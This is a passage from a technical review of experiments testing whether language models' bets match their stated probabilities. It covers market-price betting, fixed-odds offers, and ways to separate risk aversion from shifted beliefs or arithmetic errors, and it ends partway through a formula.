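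Pal and colleagues also compared each model's choices under the two goals. The same side has the advantage under both, so a model with a settled opinion should choose that side both times. The correlation between the choices was around 85–90%. They conclude that the models bet consistently, but that their bets don't match their measured beliefs.

### How much noise could explain

Both measures are sensitive to small changes in a probability near the price. Suppose the price is 0.454 and a model states 0.47 on one occasion and 0.44 on another. The best linear bet then moves from $100 on Yes to $100 on No, a change of $200, which is the largest possible.

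The expected loss from such a reversal is small. If a model states 0.47 and then bets $100 on No, its expected loss is $2.90 by its own stated probability. If it states 0.95 and makes the same bet, the expected loss is $91. Both bets are $200 from the optimum, and each counts as one directional mismatch. Rounding can also cause a reversal, because a model that would state 0.47 but rounds to the nearest 0.05 states 0.45, which is below the market price of 0.454.

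With logarithmic utility, the best bet changes less as the probability changes. It is $2.9 on Yes at 0.47 and $3.1 on No at 0.44, a difference of $6.

To see how noise could affect the match rate, suppose a model forms its estimate twice, once to state a probability and once to bet. Both estimates vary around the same typical value with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the model always makes the bet that the second estimate favors. The bet and the stated probability then match as follows.

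| Distance of the typical estimate from the price | Chance that one estimate falls on the usual side | Chance that the bet matches the stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 points | 66% | 55% |
| 5 points | 84% | 73% |
| 10 points | 98% | 96% |

A model that always acts on its beliefs could still have a match rate between 50% and 79% if its estimates were often within a few points of the price, so the rate alone doesn't show that a model ignores its beliefs when it bets. How much of the mismatch this explains depends on how many of the 366 questions were close calls, which a breakdown of the match rate by distance from the price would show. If the models still bet on the wrong side when they stated 0.80 and the price was 0.40, noise of a few points could not be the reason.

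The comparison with never betting has a similar weakness. If the price is 0.50 and a model's estimates average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best stake according to any one estimate is $16 on average, so a bettor who never bets is $16 from the optimum on average. The model bets on a second, independent estimate, so its stake is √2 times as far from the optimum, or about $23 on average. A model that follows its current estimate exactly therefore scores worse than one that never bets, as long as its average estimate is within about 9 points of the price.

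Two of the findings don't fit this explanation. If both estimates vary around the same value and each falls above the price with probability a, the match rate is a² + (1 − a)², which is never less than one half. Noise can therefore lower the match rate to 50% but no further, and Pal and colleagues report that the GPT models fall below 50%. The strength of this evidence depends on how far below 50% they fall. With 366 questions, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so mismatches on 52% of the questions could easily be due to chance, while 60% would be nearly four standard errors from one half.

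The bets made under linear and logarithmic utility also agreed with each other much more often than either agreed with the stated probability. If noise were the only problem, these rates should be about the same. The reported agreement between the bets was 0.85 to 0.90. If that is a correlation and the model chose Yes about half the time, the two bets were on the same side for 92% to 95% of questions. If it is simply the share of matching bets, it is still above the best match rate with measured confidence. Unless the stated probabilities are far noisier than the estimates behind the bets, something must differ consistently between when the models state a probability and when they bet.

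### Problems with the betting prompt

The most obvious difference is that a model sees the price only after it has answered the probability question, when it has to bet. The printed prompt for the revenue question then instructs the model to estimate the true probability itself and compare its estimate with the price, 0.454. So the model has to make a second estimate, this time after seeing the forecast of at least a hundred people.

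It isn't clear how far a model should trust that forecast. In the paper's text, Pal and colleagues say they stressed to the models that the market is fair and free of arbitrage, meaning that no combination of bets guarantees a profit. In the printed prompt, the payouts match the market probabilities exactly, but it includes a warning that the market "is inefficient and may not reflect the true odds". Both descriptions can be true if "fair" refers only to the payouts. Even so, a model that knows little about AI companies' finances could sensibly give the crowd a lot of weight despite the warning.

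Moving an estimate part of the way toward the price does not justify changing sides, but noise can then easily push the estimate past the price. Suppose a model would state 0.60 every time without a price, and gives the price 80% of the weight once it sees 0.454. Its new estimate averages 0.483, only 3 points above the price. If that estimate varies by 5 points from run to run, the model will bet on No 28% of the time.

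A model that fully adopts the crowd's forecast has no reason to bet, because both sides have an average gain of zero and the best stake under logarithmic utility is zero. But the prompt requires a bet, so the model has to pick a side for some other reason, and its choice will match its earlier stated probability only by luck. Under logarithmic utility, most models also failed to beat a bettor who never bets, a policy the prompt didn't allow them to follow. They could have come close by staking a dollar, but the instructions gave them no reason to.

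Answers that defer to the market can lower the match rate to about half. For the rate to fall clearly below half, something must push the bets toward the wrong side more often than not, and the example in the prompt could do this. In that example, the model's true probability is 0.554, the market's is 0.454, and the Kelly bet is $18.3 on Yes. The arithmetic is right, but the prompt has no corresponding example for No.

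Suppose the example leads a model to buy Yes on every question, and its stated probability is below the price on 60% of them. Its bets would then match its stated probabilities only 40% of the time. If the prompt for linear utility contains a similar example, the model would also choose the same side under both goals. Noise could not produce either result, but this model would produce both even though its bets depend on neither its beliefs nor the question. A weaker tendency to buy Yes would have a smaller effect of the same kind.

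There is no evidence that the models did this, but it would be easy to test. A tally of Yes and No bets would reveal any strong preference for Yes. Researchers could also change the example to No, or ask whether the companies' revenue will stay below $100 billion, and see whether the bets follow the change in wording. The coin-toss warm-up can't test this, because its prompt gives one example for each side.

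The warm-up prompt has a different flaw, which is a wrong stake in its example. With heads priced at 0.25, the example stakes $13.3 on Yes if the true probability of heads is 0.35, and $13.3 on No if it is 0.15. The Yes stake is correct, since (0.35 − 0.25)/0.75 is 13.3%. The No stake should be $40, since (0.25 − 0.15)/0.25 is 40%. Whoever wrote the example seems to have divided by 0.75 in both cases.

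This error probably had little effect. It concerns the size of a stake, not the side, and GPT-4o and the Gemini models placed perfect bets anyway. GPT-4o mini missed by more when the best bet was on tails ($21, against $8 for heads), which a misleading example might help explain, but Mistral missed by about the same amount in both cases. The scoring also appears to use the correct formula. With heads at 0.75, Gemma bet on heads and scored a distance of 94. The mistaken formula would make $100 on tails the best logarithmic bet, so any bet on heads would be at least $100 away.

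The example in the Metaculus prompt could also distort stakes. A model that copies the $18.3 instead of calculating its own stake is right only if its stated probability is 10 points above the price. If it had stated 0.504, the best stake would be $9.2, and the copied stake would be $9.1 too large. The model would have chosen the right side, but its stake would be almost as far from the best one as a stake of zero.

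### Faulty elicitation or no stable belief

Pal and colleagues suggest that poor methods of extracting a model's confidence may account for some of the mismatches. The models would then have beliefs, but the researchers would be comparing the bets with numbers that misrepresent those beliefs. It is also possible that the models have no stable beliefs, and that their confidence depends on how someone asks for it.

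Poor elicitation is a convincing explanation for the token-based measure, which can point to No when a model has good reason to buy Yes. It is less convincing for stated probabilities, since the model writes an analysis before giving its number. Researchers can test part of this explanation without bets against a price, because Yamin and colleagues derive conditions under which reported probabilities can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent. But even perfect elicitation would only reveal what the model believes before it sees the price. If the price changes that belief, the bets and the elicited numbers will still differ.

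The models chose the same side in linear and logarithmic bets most of the time, which counts against the idea that a model has no settled opinion at all from one prompt to the next. However, the two betting prompts share a question and a price, and perhaps an example too. A model that works out a new estimate in each context could give nearly the same answer to both and a different one to a question without a price. Its belief would be stable across similar prompts without being a single number that it uses in every context.

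The experiment could have separated these possibilities by also recording the estimate the model forms when it bets. The betting prompt already instructs the model to form one, but the researchers compare the bet with the estimate from the earlier question. Suppose a model first states 0.60, then settles on 0.42 after reading that the market is at 0.454, and stakes $7.5 on No. That bet is on the wrong side given the first estimate, but it is the best logarithmic bet given the second. If most mismatches were of this kind, the models would be acting on their beliefs, and the open question would be why seeing the market price moved those beliefs past that price. If the bets also contradicted the second estimate, the case for a gap between belief and action would be much stronger.

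## Bets accepted or declined at fixed odds

Smolin and Wilder's September 2026 experiment avoids two problems with the market experiment, because the models can decline a bet and don't see a crowd's forecast. The researchers also wrote two other versions of each bet that pose the same decision without gambling. They found that weaker models often need a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another version, while the strongest models show little difference.

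### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder asked nine models sixteen questions about 500 cases in each of three domains. The models are three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 called Luna and Terra.

| Domain | Event | Decision | Test cases in which the event was true |
|---|---|---|---|
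| Kidney disease | The patient has chronic kidney disease | Screen the patient or not | 18% |
| Werewolf | A certain player is a werewolf | Vote to eliminate the player or not | 48% |
| Survey experiments | Condition A has a higher average answer than condition B | Run the next experiment on A or on B | 40% |

A kidney case is one patient's profile, such as a 70-year-old man with no history of hypertension or diabetes. A Werewolf case is the transcript of a game up to a certain turn. In a survey case, the model reads what two groups of participants saw and predicts which group gave higher answers. In one survey, participants read a news article about either rising share prices or a ranking of phone networks, then rated how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year.

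Three of the sixteen questions ask how likely the event is, in the three formats described earlier. The other thirteen are decisions. One of them contains no odds or costs and simply asks, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve form four sets of three. These are the kidney versions in the set with a break-even probability of 20%:

| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
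| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Error costs | Failing to screen a patient who has the disease costs 4 times as much as screening one who doesn't |
| Bet | Accepting gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not; declining gives 0 |

The same choice is best in all three versions for anyone who cares only about averages. At a probability p, the average loss is 1 − p from screening and 4p from not screening. Screening has the smaller average loss when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 20%, which is also the probability at which the bet breaks even. The other three sets correspond to the bets at 2, 9 and 19 to 1.

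Each question has its own prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before every answer. All sixteen prompts give the same evidence about a case. If a model agrees to screen a patient under the cost version but refuses the bet, the patient's profile can't explain the difference, but chance variation between the two runs could. Distinguishing chance from a real difference requires statistical analysis.

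### One belief behind the answers

The simplest comparison, counting how often a model accepts the bets that its stated probability favors, has the same limitation here as in the market experiment. It can't distinguish between a model whose estimates vary from run to run and one whose bets are consistently out of line with its stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder fit a set of equations that treats the variation and the consistent mismatch as separate quantities.

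They assume that each case has a single unobserved number z between 0 and 1, called the latent belief, and that all sixteen answers about the case depend on z and otherwise differ only by chance.

The stated probability is a random draw from a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

The mean of this distribution is z, so a latent belief of 25% means that the model would state 25% on average for cases like this one. The standard deviation is √(z(1 − z)/(φ + 1)), where a higher φ means that the model's answers cluster more tightly. If z is 25%, the stated probability typically differs from 25% by about 9 points when φ is 20 and by about 4 points when φ is 100.

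Each decision follows a curve that rises with the latent belief. For a bet, it is

logit Pr(accept) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A higher α makes the model more willing to accept at any level of belief. The slope β, which has to be positive, determines how quickly acceptance rises as belief does. Every decision has its own α and β for each model and domain.

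The decision threshold is the value of z at which the model accepts half the time. At that value the right-hand side is zero, so logit(z) = −α/β.

A hypothetical model might have α = 1.7 and β = 2 for a bet at 4 to 1. Then −α/β is −0.85, which corresponds to a threshold of about 30%, although the bet breaks even at 20%.

| Latent belief | Expected gain from accepting, in points | Chance that the model accepts |
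|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.50 | 6% |
| 20% | 0 | 25% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 40% | 1.00 | 71% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 85% |

At 25%, the model should accept every time but accepts in only 38% of runs. A model with α = 6.8 and β = 8 has almost the same threshold but a much steeper curve, accepting 12% of the time at 25% and 97% of the time at 40%. A consistent reluctance to bet moves the threshold. Random variation in a model's estimates flattens the curve without moving the threshold, if it is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds.

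The equations can also be used to infer beliefs from answers. Suppose the invented model's latent belief for a patient is either 15% or 30%, both equally likely beforehand, and the model states 25%. With φ = 20, that answer is about twice as likely if the belief is 30% as if it is 15%, so the probability that the belief is 30% rises from one half to 67%. The model then declines the 4 to 1 bet. It would decline 85% of the time if its belief were 15% and half the time if its belief were 30%, so the refusal lowers the probability that the belief is 30% to 55%. Smolin and Wilder do this for the whole range of beliefs from 0 to 1, using many answers at once.

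The researchers don't know φ, α or β beforehand, so they choose the values and the distribution of beliefs across cases that together make the observed answers most probable. They use about 64% of the cases for this, another 16% to decide when to stop the fitting, and the rest for testing. The odds in the prompts don't enter the equations, so a threshold near 20% for the 4 to 1 bet is a finding about the language model rather than something built into the fitting.

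To check whether a single latent number per case and a simple curve were too crude, Smolin and Wilder repeated the analysis with curves that could bend at several points, and with a second latent number for each case. Neither change made much difference to how well they could predict a model's answers. The second number could have captured a taste for betting that varied from case to case, so there is little sign that such a taste had much influence. The analysis can represent a constant reluctance to bet without a second number, because that reluctance lowers α.

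### Thresholds for the same decision in different words

If a model followed every prompt exactly, its four thresholds would be 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3% in all three versions. Smolin and Wilder plot the actual thresholds for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds are closest to those values, and the thresholds of the less capable models are progressively further away.

The weaker models' thresholds also depend on the version, and many of these models need a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to take the matching action. Suppose the invented model has its 30% threshold for the bet and a correct 20% threshold for the cost version, with a slope of 2 in both. For a patient at 25%, it would recommend screening in 64% of runs but accept the bet in only 38%. Someone who saw only the screening decisions would overestimate its willingness to bet.

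This is a milder fault than betting on the wrong side. The invented model turns down favorable bets when its belief is between 20% and 30%, and so forgoes at most half a point per offer on average. Pal and colleagues' models couldn't refuse a bet, so the two experiments measure different failures. The good results for GPT-5.6 Terra therefore don't show how it would have bet against a market price.

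#### Reasons for a higher threshold

Smolin and Wilder don't say whether these differences are irrational. They mention that a dislike of risk could justify behaving differently when a decision is a bet. At least two other explanations are possible.

One is a habit of declining. The nearly rational decision makers in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* include an agent that weighs its expected gain against the cost of departing from a default policy. Many developers train their models with a similar penalty for moving too far from earlier behavior. For a bet at 4 to 1, such an agent follows

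logit Pr(accept) = k(5p − 1) + logit(d),

where p is its belief, d is how often it accepts by default, and k is the weight it gives to each point of expected gain. If d is 50%, the last term is zero and the threshold is 20%, the break-even point. With k = 2 and a default of accepting 27% of bets, the threshold is about 30%. This agent has an accurate view of its own beliefs and no dislike of risk. It just tends to turn bets down. A model could easily pick up that tendency from text that warns against gambling, while medical text might make it more inclined to screen.

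The other explanation is that the offer changes what the model believes. As with a market price, moving an estimate part of the way toward the break-even probability doesn't justify a different choice, because the estimate stays on the same side of break-even. The shift flattens the curve, since every estimate is now closer to the break-even point, but it doesn't move the threshold.

The threshold would rise only if the model took an offer at 4 to 1 as a sign that the probability is below 20%. That would be a sensible inference if the offer came from a bookmaker, who wants to make money. Smolin and Wilder's prompt doesn't specify who is offering the bet, so the model has less reason to be suspicious.

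### Long odds, on one side only

All four bets break even at or below 33.3%, so it is hard to tell whether a model is reluctant to bet or is ignoring the odds. Suppose a model ignores the odds and accepts any bet on an event it considers at least 30% likely. This 30% threshold is well above the break-even point for three of the bets and just below it for the fourth, so the model would look cautious. The same model would look reckless if the bets broke even at 50% and 80%.

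*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* uses break-even points from 9.1% to 90.9% and reports much worse results. When the small models it tested answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated. A model that chose at random would contradict it half the time. The models gave the probability and the decision in one reply, so a change of belief between conversations can't explain these errors.

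That result covers eight versions of each decision, including insurance, a flat fee and a bookmaker's bet. It shows that small models often misapply payoffs, but because it counts wrong acceptances and wrong refusals together, it doesn't show whether they are especially reluctant to bet. The models have at most 12 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a model like GPT-5.6 Terra.

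The limited range of odds matters more in Smolin and Wilder's Werewolf and survey domains than in their kidney disease domain. The event was true in 48% of the Werewolf test cases and 40% of the survey test cases, so reasonable estimates will often be above all four break-even points, and the model should then accept every bet. Such cases can reveal a strong reluctance to bet, but they are poor evidence of whether a model's threshold is at 5% or 10%. Kidney disease is rarer, so more of the model's estimates should fall in the range where the odds determine whether it should accept.

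If a model accepted nearly every bet of a certain kind, its estimated threshold would depend on a few refusals and on the assumed shape of the curve. This doesn't seem to have been common. For a separate analysis of the test cases, Smolin and Wilder excluded any combination of model, domain and decision with fewer than six answers on either side, which removed only 15 of 351. The models therefore gave both answers reasonably often in most combinations, although this doesn't guarantee a precise threshold for each one.

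Another gap in the design is that every bet pays off if the event happens. Without bets against the event, the design can't distinguish a model that believes the event is unlikely from one that tends to decline bets, since both will decline. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* has the same gap because its bookmaker lets the model bet on Yes or decline, but not bet on No.

#### Other differences between the versions

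The three versions have the same break-even points, but the model gives advice in the betting version and casts a vote itself in the matching Werewolf versions. Part of any difference in results could therefore come from the difference between advising and acting, rather than from the bet alone.

The difference between these two thresholds may also depend partly on how models treat screening and betting on illness in general. Many models probably recommend screening even when the probability of illness is low, because it is an ordinary medical precaution. They may decline a bet that wins points if a patient is ill because it seems distasteful, even though it harms nobody.

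The survey experiments avoid that problem but have another. In the matching decisions, a model that rejects condition A has to choose condition B, whereas a model that declines a bet can do nothing. A general preference for doing nothing would therefore raise the threshold for accepting a bet without affecting the matching decisions.

Each of these differences would explain a higher threshold for bets better in some of the three domains than in others. If the gap were about the same for patients, players and survey answers, reluctance to bet would be a more convincing explanation than something peculiar to one domain. Asking the model to bet its own points instead of recommending a bet, with everything else unchanged, would test the effect of asking for a recommendation.

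### Biased numbers and cautious bets

Smolin and Wilder measure belief on a scale derived from the probabilities the models state. Their equations define the belief, z, as the average stated probability, so the stated probability is correct on average by definition. A threshold of 30% means that the model accepts half of the bets on cases for which it would state about 30%. This helps predict bets from stated probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the bets or the stated probabilities differ from what the model "really" believes.

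Consider two models that are offered 4 to 1. The cautious model states its beliefs accurately but wants a margin of safety, so it accepts half the time at 30%. The other model has no such caution and accepts half the time when it believes the probability is 20%, but it overstates its beliefs. Whenever it believes 20%, it states 30%. More precisely, the log-odds of its stated probability are always 0.54 higher than those of its belief b:

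logit(z) = logit(b) + 0.54.

Its bets follow its belief with a slope of 2 and a threshold of 20%:

logit Pr(accept) = 2 × (logit(b) − logit(0.20)).

Replacing logit(b) with logit(z) − 0.54 gives

logit Pr(accept) = 1.7 + 2 × logit(z), approximately.

The overstating model's curve is the same as the cautious model's. For a patient about whom both state 25%, each accepts 38% of the time, even though the overstating model believes the probability is only 16%. Adding more cases, however many, would not distinguish the two models, because both descriptions predict the same stated probabilities and bets.

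A bet against the event could distinguish the overstating model from the cautious one. Suppose both models can risk 4 points to win 1 if the patient doesn't have the disease. This bet is favorable if the probability of disease is below 20%. The overstating model, at 16%, should lean toward accepting it. The cautious model, at 25%, should lean toward declining, both because the bet is unfavorable at that probability and because the model is reluctant to take risks.

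Researchers need an assumption of this kind because strange enough beliefs and preferences can explain any behavior, as Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs*, a blog post on the ideas behind this research. To draw definite conclusions about a model's beliefs, they have to choose a standard for how beliefs, statements and actions should fit together. The experiment uses the stated probabilities as the reference and judges the bets against them. The researchers could instead have used the bets as the reference, by assuming that every model accepts half the time at the break-even point. The same data would then show a model that bets correctly but overstates its probabilities.

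The matched decisions reduce the ambiguity, though the threshold version helps less than it might seem. A model that overstates its beliefs may produce the same inflated number when told to "screen if the probability is at least 20%", and compare that number with 20%. Its threshold in that version would then be correct when measured in stated probabilities. If its bets followed its lower belief, their threshold would be higher on the same scale, and the gap between the two thresholds would come entirely from the inflated numbers.

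A prompt that states penalties for errors is a better comparison. Like the bet, it gives the model no probability to compare with its own and requires the same arithmetic to find the break-even point. If inflated probabilities were the only problem, the model's thresholds should be too high by the same amount in both prompts. If its threshold is higher for the bet than for the equivalent penalties, something else in the betting prompt must be affecting its choice.

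## Telling a different belief from caution about risk or a faulty calculation

Suppose a model states a 60% probability for an event, then declines a bet that wins 2 if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The model may use a lower probability when it bets, be averse to risk, be reluctant to gamble at all, or miscalculate the break-even point. Any of these would explain the refusal, but they predict different answers to other offers. Researchers can tell many of them apart by changing the size of the stake, offering the other side of the bet, or giving the model the probability.

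### How much a dislike of risk can explain

A bettor who values money by its logarithm needs slightly better odds than one who cares only about the average gain. If this bettor has 10 units of wealth, winning the bet leaves 12 and losing it leaves 9. The break-even probability p solves

p × log(12/10) + (1 − p) × log(9/10) = 0,

which gives 36.6%, compared with 33.3% for the average gain. Such a bettor has good reason to decline at 35%, but should accept at 60%. It would decline at 60% only if the stake were about three quarters of everything it owned. Even the 30% threshold in the earlier example of a bet at 4 to 1 would require a stake of more than a quarter of the bettor's wealth. A prompt that offers a few points and mentions no wealth gives a model little reason to be that careful.

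Loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains, can have a larger effect. If a loss counts λ times as much as a gain of the same size, a bet that wins r and loses 1 breaks even when p × r = λ × (1 − p), or at

p = λ/(λ + r).

Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis of experiments with people found an average λ of 1.96. At that value, the bet at 2 to 1 breaks even at 49.5%. A bettor would decline at 60% only if λ were above 3. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, later showed the meta-analysis's abstract to language models to see whether it would change their choices.

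Changing the stake while keeping the odds at 2 to 1 helps to identify which kind of caution a bettor has. The table shows the lowest probability at which each of three bettors would accept the bet. The first has logarithmic utility and 10 units of wealth, the second dislikes gambling and accepts only bets with an average gain of at least 0.2 units, and the third gives losses 1.5 times the weight of gains.

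| Stake and possible win | Logarithmic utility | Fixed dislike of gambling | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to win 0.2 | 33.7% | 100% | 42.9% |
| 1 to win 2 | 36.6% | 40% | 42.9% |
| 5 to win 10 | 50% | 34.7% | 42.9% |

Larger stakes make the first bettor more cautious and the second less cautious. They don't affect the third, or a model that bets on a lower probability than it states. A model that refuses to gamble on principle would decline every offer in the table, whatever the probability. For such a model, it is more informative to reword the bet as a decision with penalties for errors, as Smolin and Wilder did.

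### Offers on both sides

Now suppose the model that states 60% really believes 45% when it bets. An even bet on the event, which wins 1 or loses 1, has an average gain of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, so the model declines it. An even bet against the event has an average gain of 0.1, so the model accepts it. A very cautious model that believes 60% declines both, because the bet against the event is unfavorable and the bet on the event has an average gain of only 0.2, which is too small for such a cautious model to accept the risk.

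Researchers can estimate a model's belief and its caution separately by offering it bets at a range of payouts, both for and against the event. The table shows three models that all state 60%, and the smallest win per unit staked that each would accept.

| What the model believes and how it treats losses | Smallest win, betting on the event | Smallest win, betting against the event |
|---|---|---|
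| 60%, losses count once | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 45%, losses count once | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 60%, losses count double | 1.33 | 3.00 |

With only the bets on the event, the second and third models would be hard to tell apart, because they start to accept at nearly the same odds. The bets against the event separate them clearly. If q is the model's belief, the smallest wins it accepts are

R = λ(1 − q)/q for bets on the event, and S = λq/(1 − q) for bets against it.

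Multiplying R by S eliminates the belief, q, and gives λ = √(R × S). Dividing R by S eliminates the caution, λ, and gives (1 − q)/q = √(R/S). For the third model, λ is √(1.33 × 3) = 2 and (1 − q)/q is √(1.33/3) = 0.67, which corresponds to a belief of 60%.

This calculation assumes the model is equally cautious on both sides, which may be wrong if it has the distaste for betting on illness mentioned earlier.

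A model may also decline both sides because it is unsure of the probability. Economists call a preference for known over unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion, and one standard theory describes it as judging each option by the least favorable probability in a plausible range. If the event's probability could be anywhere from 45% to 70%, the model uses 45% to judge a bet on the event and 70% to judge a bet against it, so it declines both bets at even odds. The formulas above would make it look like a loss-averse bettor with a belief of 58% and a λ of 1.7. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Tak and colleagues found ambiguity aversion in language models, so this explanation is worth testing.

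#### Splitting a budget between two tickets

Andrews describes several ways to check whether an agent's answers fit together. In the oldest, which comes from de Finetti, an opponent chooses a positive or negative stake at the agent's stated probability, and the agent must take the other side. Because the agent can't decline the bet, this method can't measure caution.

In a more recent method, by Echenique and Saito, the model receives a budget and splits it between tickets that pay out in different outcomes, at prices that change from round to round. Their test checks whether a single belief and a single attitude to risk could explain all the purchases. It allows any degree of caution, but not a taste for risk.

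A model's purchases can reveal its belief. Suppose a model has 100 units to spend. A Yes ticket costs 0.60 and a No ticket costs 0.40, and each pays 1 if it wins. Buying 100 of each uses the whole budget and guarantees a payment of 100. A cautious model that believes Yes has a 60% chance should do this, because the prices match its belief and an uneven split would add risk without raising the expected payment.

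A model that believes Yes has a 45% chance should hold more No tickets than Yes tickets. Starting from 100 of each, it can give up 2 Yes tickets to get 3 No tickets. By its own estimate, it loses 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 and gains 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 on average. With logarithmic utility, it would keep trading until it had 75 Yes tickets and 137.5 No tickets. Even a very cautious model should make some trade, because a small enough one adds almost no risk. Ordinary caution can't explain why a model that states 60% would buy more No tickets than Yes tickets at these prices.

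Varying the prices also helps identify ambiguity aversion. A cautious model with a single belief holds equal numbers of both tickets only when the price matches that belief, while the model with the range from 45% to 70% would do so at any Yes price in that range. Andrews writes that there appear to be no tests of this type on language models.

### Gambles whose probabilities are given

Neither a ladder of bets nor a ticket purchase rules out bad arithmetic. A gamble with a known probability isolates arithmetic errors better, because the model doesn't have to estimate the probability. The coin-toss warm-up in the market experiment used such gambles, but it had only a handful of bets. Marks and Vollberg (2026) provide far more data in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They were studying how models rate the feelings that go with gains and losses, but they also recorded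 nine models' choices between a gamble and a sure outcome.

Every gamble had two equally likely results, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. A third could win or lose money, and the alternative was a guaranteed £0. Another third paid either a prize or nothing, and the alternative was a smaller guaranteed prize. The rest cost either some money or nothing, and the alternative was a smaller guaranteed loss. Each model played 30 simulated participants who made 90 choices each, with a separate prompt for every choice.

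The table shows how often each model took the gamble when the gamble's average result was better than, worse than or equal to the sure outcome. A gamble can therefore count as worse even if its average gain is positive. For example, an even chance of £10 or nothing is worth £5 on average, less than a guaranteed £6.

| Model | Gamble better | Gamble worse | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
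| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |

Caution makes a model turn down some gambles with a better average result than the sure outcome, but it gives the model no reason to take gambles with a worse one. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the worse gambles, so caution can't be its main problem. It seems to favor gambling, calculate badly, or both. Llama 4 Maverick took few gambles, and a better average raised that rate by only 9 percentage points, which looks like a general reluctance to gamble combined with little sensitivity to the amounts. GPT-5.2 nearly always took the better gambles and refused the worse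 ones. When the averages were equal, it usually chose the sure outcome, a mild form of caution that doesn't lower its average result.

These rates combine gambles over gains with gambles over losses, which could hide some caution. People are often cautious about gains but take risks to avoid a sure loss. A model with that pattern would decline some good gambles over gains and accept some bad ones over losses, which could look like random error in the combined figures. Marks and Vollberg also fitted a standard model of choice that estimates loss aversion (λ) separately, and λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the language models. Even with a λ of 1.59, a bet at 2 to 1 breaks even at a 44.3% chance of winning, so loss aversion doesn't justify declining it at 60%.

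The even chances also make the arithmetic easy, because a model only has to check whether the possible win is larger than the possible loss. A model could do this perfectly and still misjudge a bet at 4 to 1 on an event with a 25% probability. Marks and Vollberg also didn't ask for any probabilities, so their results show how the models handle gambles but not whether they bet in line with the probabilities they state.

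A closer control would repeat the bet with a known probability. If a model states 60% for an event and declines a bet on it at 2 to 1, the researcher can offer the same bet on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 60 of 100 balls are red. If the model accepts, neither faulty arithmetic nor a general dislike of risk explains the first refusal. It is more likely that the model believes the event is less probable than it stated, is uncertain about the probability, or objects to betting on that particular event. If it declines the urn bet too, the first refusal is poor evidence that it believes the probability is below 60%.

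A second urn bet can help distinguish caution from a faulty rule. Suppose a model ignores the payoffs and accepts any bet with more than a 50% chance of winning. It will decline a favorable bet with a 40% chance of winning 2 and a 60% chance of losing 1, as a cautious model might. But it will accept a bet with a 60% chance of winning 1 and a 40% chance of losing 2, which a cautious model will decline because it loses 0.2 on average.

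#### Caution depends on the prompt

The urn comparison works only if a model is about equally cautious in both prompts, and there is evidence that caution can change a good deal from prompt to prompt. In Marks and Vollberg's tests, Kimi K2.5 took 94.3% of the better gambles and 10.0% of the worse ones, but 73.9% and 26.1% when the prompt included a record of earlier questions and answers. GPT-5 nano's choices barely changed.

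Yechiam and Tarabeih tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B on coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $10. They estimated loss aversion, λ, from the loss at which a model stopped accepting the toss. If it accepted a loss of $4 and rejected $5, they averaged 6/4 and 6/5 to get 1.35. GPT-4o's average was 1.09 with no added text, which they interpret as slight loss aversion. But a model with no loss aversion would score 1.10 if it accepted losses up to $5 and rejected the break-even toss at $6, so 1.09 is not evidence of a bias.

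When the prompt included Brown and colleagues' abstract, which reports strong loss aversion in people, GPT-4o's λ rose from 1.09 to 1.79. This raises the break-even probability for a bet at 2 to 1 from 35.3% to 47.2%. However, the prompt also said to answer using only the information provided, which GPT-4o may have interpreted as a request to answer as those people would. With the same abstract, Qwen's λ was only 1.17.

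In another of their experiments, the models received no such instruction but read about the choices of people in an invented experiment before making their own. GPT-4o's λ was about 1.2 to 1.3 when those people were loss averse and 1.07 when they were not. Qwen's was 1.74 in the first case and about 0.93 in the second. The number of people in the invented experiment, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference. Both models are old, but the result is a reason not to use caution measured in one prompt to correct bets made in another.

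Researchers can also change a model's choices without changing the prompt. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) added a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B. This could make the model either more likely or less likely to choose, for instance, an 80% chance of $4,000 over a sure $3,000, even though the stated probability stayed the same. The effect also carried over to tasks unlike the gambles, and the tests included ratings of how risky everyday actions are. If an intervention changes both a model's choices and its judgments of risk, it doesn't isolate caution.

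### A test that allows any preferences

All of these methods require some assumption about how a model treats gains and losses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* avoids this because, as described earlier, its nearly rational decision maker may have any preferences. This agent assigns a value to each action in each outcome, and chooses how often to take each action so as to maximize

average value − C.

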